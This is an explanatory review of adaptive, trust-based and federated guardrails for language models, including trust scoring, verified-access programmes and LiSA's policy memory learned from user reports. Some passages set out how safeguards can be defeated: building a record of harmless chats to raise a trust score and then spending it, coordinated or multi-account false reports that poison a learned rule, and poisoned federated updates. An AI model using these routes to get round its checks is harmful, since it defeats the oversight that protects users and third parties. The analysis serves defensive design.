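# Adaptive and federated guardrail policies for language models: proposals and open problems

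## What a guardrail policy is, and how it can change or be shared

A guardrail is a check outside a language model that allows, blocks or alters the model's inputs, outputs or actions. The model itself has usually had safety training that makes it refuse many harmful requests. The organisation that runs the guardrail in its own product (the operator) can change the guardrail without retraining the main model. Every guardrail applies a policy, which defines what is allowed. The policy may be a page of prose, a set of coded rules, or the numbers inside a small neural network, which people cannot easily read.

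Operators have mostly fixed the policy before release and then left it alone. Researchers and companies now propose adaptive and shared guardrails. An adaptive guardrail changes its policy after release in response to what happens in use. A shared guardrail takes its rules, policy text or weights from more than one organisation or community. Proposals often combine the two, since a lesson that one operator has learned is worth more if others can use it, though sharing can spread mistakes just as widely.

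### Where the check sits

Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, define a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in objects such as a model's input and output and determines whether and how to intervene. The simplest place for a guardrail is in front of the model, where it can stop a request before the model processes it. Another can check the finished answer and block or redact it before the user sees it. AI agents are language models that call tools to send emails, run commands or cancel orders. For agents, the check between the model and its tools matters a great deal, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, adds two more positions: a filter on the documents a system retrieves for the model to read, and a control that keeps a long conversation on a set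 course.

A guardrail's position limits what it can catch. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the company's toolkit for building agents runs input guardrails only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer. An agent in the middle can therefore call a tool with no check unless the developer attaches one to the tool. OpenAI treats human approval as a separate control, which pauses the run until someone accepts or rejects the proposed action.

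Many guardrails are themselves language models. One trained for this purpose is called a guard model, and it is usually much smaller than the model it protects. Meta's Llama Guard, an early example, is a version of its Llama 2 model that sorts requests and answers into categories the operator has specified.

### Four forms of policy

A policy is easiest to read when it is written as text. The operator puts the text into a model's prompt, next to the content to be judged. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) contrasts this with older content moderation, in which policy experts wrote guidelines and engineers then trained a classifier on labelled examples. With the policy in the prompt, an edit takes effect on the next request. Some guard models are built for this use. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes a list of policies with each request and returns a verdict on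 each policy.

When a policy is written text, a program, most likely another language model, can change it automatically by rewriting a sentence. Anyone can read the new sentence, and restoring the old one undoes the change. It is much harder to foresee how the model that follows the policy will apply the new sentence to cases its writer never thought of. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) makes the related point that moderation in online communities depends on context, time and intention, and that people work out what a rule means through deliberation and appeals, which a prompt alone does not provide.

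Coded rules leave less room for interpretation. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) turns each agent action into a record with eight fields, including the data involved, the recipient and the tool. One rule, in effect, refuses any action that would send confidential data to an external recipient. An automatic change can add, delete or rewrite a rule, split one that is too broad, or merge rules that duplicate each other. A language model proposes the edit, and an ordinary program then checks whether two rules with opposite verdicts could ever apply to the same action. For example, if the model proposed a rule allowing any email to an external recipient, the program would reject it before it took effect, because it would conflict with the rule above whenever the email held confidential data.

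A person can read such a rule and undo it by deleting a line. But when an action includes free text, a language model first fills in the record the rule checks, and if the model marks a confidential file as public, the rule never fires. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim reproducible decisions only after the record is complete.

A policy memory is a store of learned rules or past cases that a guardrail consults when it decides. In *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), each entry holds a sentence, a recommended verdict and a record of the user reports behind it. Under one entry, people in confidential professions may still share general or public information. The system looks up entries that resemble the current case and adds them to the prompt of a guard model whose weights never change. It updates the memory automatically by adding, merging or narrowing entries.

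Each entry is readable, but the store as a whole is harder to understand. Nguyen and colleagues object that nobody can directly check whether two entries in a textual memory contradict each other until a model applies them to a case, and that a new entry can cause errors in decisions the guardrail used to get right. Several of them also worked on *LiSA*, which gives the objection some weight. An operator can easily delete an entry, but the lesson may return because *LiSA* periodically rebuilds its memory from all the reports it has accumulated, so the operator probably has to remove the bad report too.

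Trained weights are the hardest form of policy to inspect. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters that the security company Sangfor retrains when a new threat appears. Each automatic change is a round of training on about 4,000 new examples, which produces a new version of the whole model. People can compare two versions only by testing them, because they can't read the changes in the weights. The guard writes a justification with each verdict, but this explains only that decision, not the overall policy. To undo a change, the operator reinstalls the previous version and loses whatever else the model learned in that round.

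In practice, a guardrail can combine these forms. A guard model with a policy in its weights may also take a written policy as input, and a numerical cut-off may set how suspicious a request must look before the guardrail blocks it. Changing the cut-off also changes the policy, just as rewriting a rule does.

### Why a fixed policy falls short

A detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, becomes less accurate as attackers change their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this decline using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. The share of jailbreaks missed by a detector trained only on the first month rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. When a detector was retrained every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, misses fell from 4% to 0.3%, and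 it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. The data is old, and the study assumes attackers who do not know about the detector. Accuracy probably declines faster against someone who probes the guardrail on purpose, and retraining a detector on its own verdicts is less reliable there, because the study found that this method fails on wholly new kinds of attack.

Ming and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gap. In the first, a familiar harm appears in an unfamiliar form, such as a dangerous request rewritten in classical Chinese. In the second, the wording is ordinary, but nobody trained the guard to recognise the harm. Their example is a bank reporting that the guardrail had let through requests for help with gambling.

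The bank example also shows why one policy will not suit everyone, even if attacks never changed. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose guardrails against risks specific to investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers, and the guardrails missed most of them. One general benchmark they discuss accepts specialised financial advice if it comes with a disclaimer. That may be sensible for a public chatbot, but a broker's legal duties to its clients may well require more.

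A clinic is likely to have the opposite problem. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) points out that medical and legal discussion can trigger a filter merely because it shares vocabulary with harmful content. A question about a lethal dose is routine for a pharmacist but alarming on a forum for teenagers. Rules also differ between forums, and members may later revise them. In a workplace example from Kim and colleagues, coworkers may share information for routine coordination but should not pass on a client's insurance details without a clear need. A vendor cannot write rules for all these settings in advance.

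### Three meanings of "federated"

People who want guardrails to draw on many organisations often call the arrangement federated, and they use the word for three quite different things.

In federated learning, several parties train one model together while each keeps its own data. A group of hospitals could build a common guard model this way. Each hospital would train the model on its own records and send a coordinator only the resulting numerical changes to the model's weights. The coordinator would average these changes, and every hospital would end up with the same weights.

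A common library works more like antivirus software. One organisation detects an attack and publishes a rule or a sample, and the others look for matches. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) is such a scheme, designed at Microsoft for services that cannot legally show each other their users' prompts. The detecting service removes personal details and converts the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It keeps only the sign of each number, as a 1 or a 0, and then flips some of these bits at random to produce a fingerprint. Each bit stays unchanged with probability e^α/(e^α + 1), which is about 88% at α = 2. A smaller α hides the prompt better but makes matching less accurate. Other services compute fingerprints from their own logs and look for near matches. In a test at enterprise scale, the reported accuracy in linking related attacks was 79.2%, which is 93%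 of the accuracy without the privacy steps. All the services in this scenario belong to one company, so the design does not address the further problem of agreement between rivals.

With local policies on a common base, everyone uses the same guard model, and each community sets its own rules. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets each operator choose which categories count as unsafe and whether sensitivity is high, medium or low. The model attaches a confidence score to its verdict, and at high sensitivity even a low-confidence "unsafe" verdict is enough to block content. Operators don't need to share what they learn with each other.

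The distinction matters most when a contributor poisons the system. A contributor is anyone whose reports, rules, data or model updates can change a guardrail, and poisoning means supplying false ones so that the system learns the wrong thing. In federated learning, a poisoned update becomes part of the weights that all the parties use, and nobody can identify it there. A false entry in a library can mislead every subscriber, but a person can find and delete it. A bad local setting doesn't spread to other parties, though a flaw in the common base affects everybody.

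### What a 1% error rate does to a million requests

Guardrails make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a legitimate request or action that the guardrail blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it allows. Even a low rate of either can produce many mistakes when traffic is high.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful. Its guardrail detects 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones.

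| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The guardrail blocks 10,890 requests, of which only about one in twelve is harmful. Catching all 1,000 harmful requests would help little, because the 9,990 mistaken blocks would remain. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would help much more, reducing mistaken blocks to 999 and raising the harmful share of all blocks to 47.4%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) reports the same percentage for a hypothetical defence with these rates, and suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of what the guardrail checks.

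Measured systems can look worse than the invented one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases, despite a respectable AUROC of 0.879. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfection. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, as in the example above, an estimated 0.4% of the detector's alerts would be right. Of the 18 guard models in *TRACE* (2026), one that stood out for low errors of both kinds on prompts missed 9.58% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of the safe ones, though on a benchmark rather than everyday traffic.

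A guardrail's false positive rate depends on the traffic it receives. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.50% of one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% of a harder set. The same product could therefore wrongly flag a much larger share of requests at a chemistry department than at a travel agency.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide, for any output, whether it breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a length limit, but not for some other policies, however precisely people define them. Kumar and colleagues make the looser, practical claim that reducing missed harms always makes a system less useful or less convenient. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guardrails they compare.

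### What to ask of a guardrail that changes

When a policy changes over time, the operator has to know who supplies the signal for each change. In the example, some of the 9,990 people with blocked requests will complain, but the senders of the 100 harmful requests that got through have good reason not to report them. A guardrail that learns only from its users' complaints may therefore become more lenient, unless someone else, like the bank with its gambling requests, looks for what it missed. The operator can't rely on block counts either. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for production use, warns that block rates are not error rates, and that measuring errors requires cases whose right answer someone has established independently.

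Systems differ in who or what approves a change. At Sangfor, staff confirm that a threat is real before retraining begins. In *VEPA*, a program checks a new rule for conflicts and holds it back until enough evidence supports it. In the weekly retraining that Piet and colleagues tested, nobody approves the changes. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* calls for identifiable people with the information, time and authority to revise a policy or suspend its use. Time may be the scarcest of these when a guardrail blocks ten thousand requests a day.

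A mistaken change does more harm the further it spreads. An entry in one operator's memory affects that operator's users, while a retrained model may go to every customer of the vendor.

Operators may also need to reverse a policy change. *Persona Guardrail* records the policy version behind every decision, so an operator who withdraws a faulty version can also find the requests it handled. It also compares the active policy with a "shadow" policy, and reviewers can examine the cases where the two disagree. Restoring an old policy does not undo actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

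## Guardrails that adjust to a user's record of trust

A guardrail needs some information about who is asking if it is to answer a pharmacist's question about a lethal dose but refuse a stranger who types the same words. A trust score changes how strictly the guardrail applies to one person, whereas systems that learn from users' reports change the policy for everyone in a deployment.

*Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Hu, Dong and Huang, 2024; revised 2025) presents an early version of this idea. Its example is a police officer who needs to know how criminals plan a crime. An ordinary guardrail refuses him every time, whatever his credentials. In the proposed design, a request that breaks no safety rule goes through as usual. If a request breaks a rule, the guardrail computes a trust score for the user, between 0 and 1, and answers only if the score reaches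 a threshold.

### How the score works

Part of the score comes from the user's own history with the model, which Hu and colleagues call direct interaction trust (DT). The guardrail counts recent safe and unsafe messages and gives older ones less weight. There is also a bonus for requests that resemble the user's earlier ones. Without that bonus, the formula is:

DT = (a + 1) / (a + n·b + 2)

Here a is the number of safe messages, b is the number of unsafe ones, and n makes an unsafe message weigh more than a safe one. A user with no history has a score of 1/2. If n is 3 and we ignore the discount for age, 18 safe messages raise the score to 19/20, or 0.95. One unsafe message then lowers it to 19/23, about 0.83, and a second lowers it to 19/26, about 0.73.

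The rest, called authority-verified trust (AT), comes from outside bodies that vouch for the user, as a university does when it confirms an email address. The guardrail multiplies each body's rating of the user by a measure of how well the user's profession fits the request, so a chemist gets more credit for a question about chemistry than for one about computer viruses. It then averages the results, giving more weight to bodies that it ranks as authoritative, that supply more evidence, or whose ratings agree with the user's past conduct. If only one body vouches for the user, these weights cancel out and AT is the rating times the fit.

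The guardrail combines the two parts as follows:

T = η·AT + (1 − η)·DT

The weight η is the share of the score based on credentials. It equals 1 when a top-ranked authority vouches for the user, so conduct doesn't count. It equals 0 when the authority ranks low or the user's average DT falls below a set minimum, so only conduct counts. Between these extremes, η rises with DT, so good conduct makes credentials count for more.

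The score also determines how much sensitive detail an answer may contain. The operator sorts reference documents into layers, each with a minimum score, and the guardrail adds a document to the model's prompt only if the user's score meets the minimum for its layer. In a demonstration with a request for bomb-making instructions, chemists who scored below 0.8 got a refusal, those above 0.8 got less critical information, and the most dangerous material required 0.95. Withholding a document doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so the layers work only if the model also refuses to supply the missing details from that training.

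### What the experiments measured

Hu and colleagues took 520 harmful prompts from public collections and added 3,000 safe ones. They had no access to real user records, so they invented users with professions, ratings and social details. In the main test, they configured every system to recognise the user as an expert in some field. They then counted how many harmful prompts each system allowed inside and outside that field.

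| Guardrail | Allowed in the user's field | Allowed outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-based guardrail | 97.53% | 0.83% |
| Llama Guard | 96.30% | 89.94% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 48.15% | 40.94% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 40.12% | 41.62% |
| GPT-4 | 27.16% | 3.07% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.32% | 3.63% |

The first Llama Guard allowed almost everything and the third almost nothing, and neither distinguished much between requests in an expert's own field and requests in someone else's. The trust-based guardrail did, but it has a component that compares the user's profession with the request, and the test mostly measures that comparison. Hu and colleagues' own follow-up also suggests that the comparison matters. For a user verified by mid-ranked authorities, the guardrail applied its most relaxed setting to 61.11% of interactions. Without the comparison, that share rose to 78.33%, and the guardrail never used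 its strictest setting.

The test also counts any answer to a harmful prompt in the expert's field as a success. This is generous, because a computer scientist doesn't need every harmful answer about computers, and the test doesn't specify why the user wants the answer. The main test used only true credentials, so the 97.53% is weak evidence of how the system would handle people who lie.

### Responses between answering and refusing

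A guardrail could keep a separate trust score for each topic and use it to decide whether to answer in full, ask about the user's purpose, advise on reducing harm, point to sources of help, or refuse gently and let the user appeal to a human. If a new user asked something alarming, the guardrail would first ask about their purpose. It could ask the same question when someone's tone suddenly differs from usual, which might matter a great deal if the person is in crisis.

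This is still only a proposed design, with obvious weaknesses. An attacker can lie about his purpose. A guardrail that compares people with their usual tone has to store data about that tone, and it may misjudge people who write in a dialect or a second language. But questioning an honest user by mistake does much less harm than refusing them by mistake, so the approach seems worth testing even if the score it uses is fairly poor.

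### Building a good record in order to spend it

In the worked example above, eighteen harmless messages bring direct trust to 0.95. An attacker could send them in a few minutes and then ask an unsafe question. His score would fall only after he had the answer. After two unsafe messages, nine more harmless ones would bring his score back to 0.8.

As defences, Hu and colleagues raise the threshold for users with weak backing, reset direct trust periodically and verify users again after every ten high-risk interactions. They also simulate a user with weak credentials who mixes harmless and sensitive requests. Each sensitive request lowers trust in the user until the guardrail blocks him. This works against an attacker who keeps asking, but it is less effective against a patient attacker who needs only one answer.

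Decay over time prevents users from relying on an old reputation, but it also erases old misconduct. Under the formula, the score of a user who stays away long enough moves back towards 1/2, whether it was high or low. Limiting trust to one topic helps more. In Hu and colleagues' design, only the credentials depend on the topic. Direct trust pools all messages, so harmless questions about cooking can raise the score applied to a question about explosives. Separate scores for each topic would prevent this, though an attacker could still build a record with harmless questions about chemistry.

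Honest specialists have the opposite problem. The police officer's job requires sensitive requests, which lower his direct trust. A top-ranked credential would protect him, but it would also protect a colleague who had turned to crime, or a thief with that colleague's password. Read strictly, the formula sets η to both 1 and 0 for a user with top credentials and bad conduct, though Hu and colleagues' discussion suggests that the credentials take precedence. For potentially catastrophic topics, they propose also requiring a human expert's approval, which seems a better safeguard than any value of η.

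### What the profile contains

Hu and colleagues list job title, social reputation, peer evaluations and family background among the attributes that outside bodies might supply. A person's family seems irrelevant to what a chatbot should tell them. A score based on these attributes needs an intrusive profile and will favour people who already have social standing.

On fairness, they argue that a changing score is kinder than a fixed list of permissions because people can regain trust through good behaviour, as they can in financial rehabilitation programmes. This helps someone with a bad record more than it helps a student, a self-taught researcher or anyone whose institution the operator doesn't know. Because the experiments used invented users, they can't show whether real groups would end up with different scores.

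### Verified access in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now relax some guardrails for users they have verified. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justified this by explaining that a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from someone who wants to fix them or from someone who wants to exploit them. By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

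The programme is now part of a product called Daybreak and has two tiers. The Blue tier reduces refusals on some models for defensive work such as malware analysis. The Red tier covers advanced security assessments and gives access to specialised cyber models. On the newest general models, OpenAI reduces refusals only for the Red tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access resembles Blue, while Red Team Access adds penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government.

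Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multistage cyber operations five times each. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Anthropic probably wanted most of the 46 blocks, since these were whole operations rather than routine defence. The test doesn't measure how often Defense Access obstructs legitimate work, but Anthropic warns approved users that this still happens.

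Neither company's published entry requirements list a run of harmless chats as a way to reach a higher tier. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A security firm seeking Red Team Access can show a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. These credentials also reflect past conduct, but other institutions keep the record, and it is much harder to fake than eighteen polite messages.

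OpenAI mostly uses an account's conduct on the platform to tighten guardrails. If an account sends many cyber or biology requests that automated systems flag as risky, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on every request the account makes to certain models, whatever the subject. The checks can delay or withhold an answer, and the user may be able to retry with a weaker model. They stop once recent activity no longer meets the criteria, so good behaviour restores normal treatment but brings no extra privileges.

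OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a harsher measure for organisations that build products on its models. OpenAI can temporarily revoke their access if suspicious activity passes a certain threshold. If the organisation gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend one person after human review and warnings. Otherwise, everyone in the organisation may lose access because of one person's conduct.

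Identity checks are a better basis than past behaviour for granting dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can easily build a record of good behaviour. But a verified person may still misuse access later, so the companies keep monitoring. Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees policy violations, and some uses, such as extortion, are prohibited in every tier. Under Hu and colleagues' formula, by contrast, a top credential can make a user's conduct irrelevant.

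Access to biology models depends even more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, which must show that the research fits their mission and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. In September 2026, OpenAI made its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, available to eligible organisations worldwide. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, academic labs at US universities can apply through a dedicated plan, while other organisations need an Enterprise or Business agreement. The same month, Anthropic announced a biology programme, developed with the US government, for Claude Mythos 5.1 and said it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon.

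### Who gets left out

OpenAI says it wants to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. Even so, individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, and those who want Blue need an identity check, a paid plan, a hardware security key and an account in a supported region. Anthropic likewise restricts individuals to its lowest tier. These restrictions have a decent security rationale, since an employer can supervise its staff and answer for them. But they disadvantage independent researchers, some of whom are as skilled and honest as corporate employees.

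Verified access doesn't solve the privacy problem either. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data to check for misuse, so a verified user hands over an identity document and still has their activity monitored. Individual researchers have less room to negotiate than organisations, which can keep any existing exemption from retention for internal use. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

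Mistakes are also hard to contest. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised, and told their owners to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by making the guardrail more accurate for everyone. Anthropic has made two such changes without requiring users to prove who they were. In August 2026 it updated the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that blocked questions fell by about 85%, by the company's own count. Anthropic also says that the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because it now lets ordinary users search for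 software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them.

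## Learning rules from reported mistakes: LiSA and related systems

When a guardrail wrongly refuses a request, the user may complain, and the operator can use the complaint to correct the guardrail for everyone. Few users complain, and some complaints are mistaken, so a system that learns from them has to learn a lot from each one without trusting it too much. LiSA, the policy memory that Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, is designed to do both. Several related systems use a language model or a benchmark, rather than users, to identify what went wrong.

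### From a complaint to a rule

During the day, LiSA uses a small language model to allow or refuse each case, and it stores the corrections users send. Each correction contains the case and the verdict the user thinks it should have had. At the end of the day, a larger model reads the new corrections and writes at most three general lessons from them, which Kim and colleagues call broad policies. One from their experiments is that the guard should consider only the information someone is sharing. For example, it should allow someone to mention a person's volunteer work even if that person also has a sensitive secret.

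Broad rules make the most of scarce reports. If someone complains about a refusal to share a conference schedule, a rule about public information can also settle later cases about lectures and trade fairs. But such a rule can easily cover too much. Suppose that 20% of all cases fall under one rule that recommends allowing them, and that a tenth of those cases should be refused. A guard that follows the rule will be wrong on 2% of all cases, however carefully it reads them. Kim and colleagues prove that narrower rules can recover at most this amount, which is

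P × min(r, 1 − r)

where P is the share of cases under the broad rule and r is the share of those that the guard should refuse. If r is 0 or 1, there is nothing to gain from narrower rules. The gain is largest where both verdicts are common.

LiSA therefore adds local rules only where similar cases carry opposite labels. An ordinary program groups the reported cases by similarity and keeps any group with at least one "allow" and one "refuse". It then writes a rule for each verdict by filling in a template with what separates the two sides. In one group, someone tells others that a man called Ben attended an event. The cases marked "allow" mostly involve public lectures and interfaith dialogue, while the cases marked "refuse" involve fringe groups with radical beliefs. The guard gets both rules, with the number of reports for and against each.

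After each day, LiSA merges broad rules with similar wording, keeping the most typical wording and adding up their evidence. It also derives the local rules again from all the reports so far. If it only added new rules to a list, near-duplicates would pile up and the contents of the memory would depend on the order in which reports arrived.

For each new case, LiSA retrieves at most two broad rules and two local ones. The guard is prompted to decide whether each rule applies before it gives a verdict. If LiSA finds no usable rule, the guard decides as it would without a memory.

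### How much evidence a rule needs

LiSA withholds a broad rule from the guard until enough reports support it. The share of reports in its favour would be a poor test, because a rule with a single supporting report would score 100%. LiSA instead calculates

confidence = the 5% quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

where s is the number of supporting reports and c is the number of contradicting ones. The Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible accuracy of the rule is, given those counts. It starts from the assumption that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The 5% quantile is the accuracy that the rule exceeds with 95% probability. Without contradictions, the formula reduces to 0.05^(1/(s + 1)).

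| Supporting reports, with none against | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.87 |

A rule needs five supporting reports to pass the default threshold of 0.55. One contradicting report raises the requirement to seven, and two raise it to about nine.

An operator can set separate thresholds for rules that recommend allowing and rules that recommend refusing. A mistaken "allow" rule can leak private data, while a mistaken "refuse" rule usually only hinders work. A cautious operator might therefore raise the threshold for "allow" rules to 0.8, which a rule would need 13 uncontradicted reports to meet. Kim and colleagues offer this as an option but don't claim to have shown it works. In their simulations, the surviving rules often became so well supported that varying the thresholds revealed little.

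Once a rule passes, its expected error is provably at most (1 − τ) + δ, where τ is the threshold and δ is the quantile. At the default settings, this limit is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, which is no better than a coin toss. That is the worst case. For a rule with five supporting reports and none opposing it, the same model gives an expected error of one in seven. Both figures assume that the reports are a representative sample of the cases the rule will later decide.

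LiSA's way of counting fits this assumption poorly. It groups all of a day's reports together and sets a new rule's starting support to the number of reports that share its verdict, whatever their subject. Suppose six users complain about refusals on six different subjects, one of them conference schedules, and nobody reports anything else that day. A new "allow" rule about conference schedules would start with a support of six and pass the threshold at once.

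Merging can inflate the count further, since it adds the support of similar rules even when they come from the same reports. One published example has a support of 170, which almost certainly includes some reports more than once. The longest simulations had only 500 cases, only mistakes produced reports, and the unaided guard would probably have made around a hundred mistakes.

Local rules don't have to pass any threshold. Kim and colleagues argue that a threshold would hide the disagreement these rules are meant to reveal. But a single dissenting report makes a group mixed, so one mistaken report among nine sound ones can produce a local rule that recommends the wrong verdict. The guard then has to use the counts to decide how much weight to give that rule.

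### What LiSA's experiments measured

Kim and colleagues simulated a deployment on three collections of test cases. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ cover whether it is appropriate to share information in a given setting, and AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The guard received 50 cases a day for ten days on the privacy collections and 60 a day for five days on AgentHarm. At the end of each day, each adaptive method received the correct verdicts for the cases it had got wrong. They then tested each method on separate cases, 500 for each privacy collection and 116 for AgentHarm.

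The LiSA paper compares its system with three other kinds of memory. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, a list of safety checks. Synapse retrieves similar past cases without drawing general lessons from them. ReasoningBank writes general lessons but, in the simplified version tested in the paper, has no local rules or confidence threshold.

The table gives the average macro-F1 over the three collections on the last day, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to performance on "allow" and "refuse" cases. For two of the columns, Kim and colleagues randomly flipped some of the reported labels.

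| Method | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Guard without memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

General lessons clearly help when the labels are correct, but they also spread mistakes. With a fifth of the labels flipped, ReasoningBank fell slightly below Synapse. A wrong label in Synapse affects only cases that resemble the original, while in ReasoningBank it can become a rule that affects many other cases.

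Kim and colleagues also removed parts of LiSA to see what each contributed. With correct labels, removing the local rules lowered the score most, from 0.962 to 0.931. Removing the confidence threshold lowered it only to 0.959, though results varied about twice as much between runs. The threshold mattered more when 20% of the labels were wrong. Without it, LiSA scored 0.854, about the same as ReasoningBank. A threshold based on the plain share of supporting reports raised the score to 0.883, and the Beta rule raised it to 0.917.

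LiSA's performance also depends on which model writes the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them in the main experiments. When Kim and colleagues had the small guard model write them instead, the score fell to 0.915, losing about a third of LiSA's improvement. They warn that one badly written rule can persist and affect many later decisions, because few reports arrive to correct it. Using a smaller model to save money on this step seems unwise, since the larger model runs only when there are new reports.

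These results make a good case for LiSA's design when reports are honest and cover every mistake. Real users won't supply reports like that.

### When reporters make the same mistake

In the test with flipped labels, each label independently had a 20% chance of being wrong, so the chance that five reports on the same kind of case were all wrong was 1 in 3,125. Usually the wrong labels are mixed with correct ones, so they count as contradictions and lower the rule's confidence.

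People who work together often share the same mistaken belief. Suppose a sales manager tells her team that they may send clients' phone numbers to a partner firm, although company policy forbids it. The guardrail correctly refuses, and five members of the team report the refusal as a mistake. LiSA then has five supporting reports and no contradictions, so a rule allowing the practice gets a confidence of 0.61 and takes effect. The formula would give the rule the same score if five strangers had reached that view independently.

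A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because twenty people repeating the same misunderstanding produce a confidence of 0.87. An attacker could get the same effect by filing false reports from several accounts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that live reports may be correlated or systematically wrong, but the random flips don't test for either.

An employer could limit the damage by counting one report per team, which would reduce the sales team's five reports to one and the rule's confidence to 0.22. This would discard some valid evidence, and it wouldn't help if the whole company shared the misunderstanding. It is probably still worth doing where the operator knows who works with whom. The operator of a public chatbot doesn't have that information, and one person can open many accounts.

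### The mistakes nobody reports

Kim and colleagues' simulation includes a report of every mistake, whether the guard was too strict or too lenient. Real users mostly report refusals, and rarely harmful help that they wanted. The person harmed, such as a client whose details leaked, may never learn that a guardrail was involved.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can loosen a guardrail. A company's staff make 1,000 requests a month to send client information outside the company. Of these, 800 are legitimate and 200 are harmful. The guardrail wrongly refuses 40 of the legitimate requests and wrongly allows 40 of the harmful ones. Staff complain about half of the wrong refusals, and nobody reports the leaks.

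LiSA now has 20 reports in favour of allowing such requests and none against, which gives a confidence of 0.87. If people had reported all 80 mistakes, LiSA would have had 40 reports on each side and a confidence of about 0.41, too low to pass. The missing reports also prevent LiSA from writing local rules, because a group of cases all labelled "allow" doesn't count as mixed.

Suppose the new rule leads the guard to allow half of the requests it used to refuse, legitimate and harmful alike.

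| Invented example, per month | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests refused | 40 | 20 |
| Complaints about refusals | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful requests allowed | 40 | 120 |
| Reports of harmful requests allowed | 0 | 0 |

Complaints have halved, so the guardrail appears to have improved, but it now allows three times as many harmful requests. The ten remaining complaints add support to the rule. Raising the threshold for "allow" rules to 0.9 would only delay this, since 28 complaints would pass it and the company would have that many in the second month.

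The operator needs information about the requests that nobody complains about. Before the rule is added, the guardrail allows 800 requests a month, of which 40 are harmful. If staff checked a random 100 of the 800, they would expect to find five harmful ones. That would be enough for LiSA to treat the cases as mixed and write local rules. But if each finding counted as one contradicting report, the broad rule would still pass, with a confidence of 0.64. The five findings represent 40 harmful requests, so the operator should give them more weight than five complaints.

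The bias from selective reporting is strongest when the user wanted the harmful result or when somebody else suffers from it, as in the privacy cases that make up most of Kim and colleagues' test. If an agent instead deletes the user's own files, the user will probably report the guardrail for allowing it.

### Systems that don't wait for users

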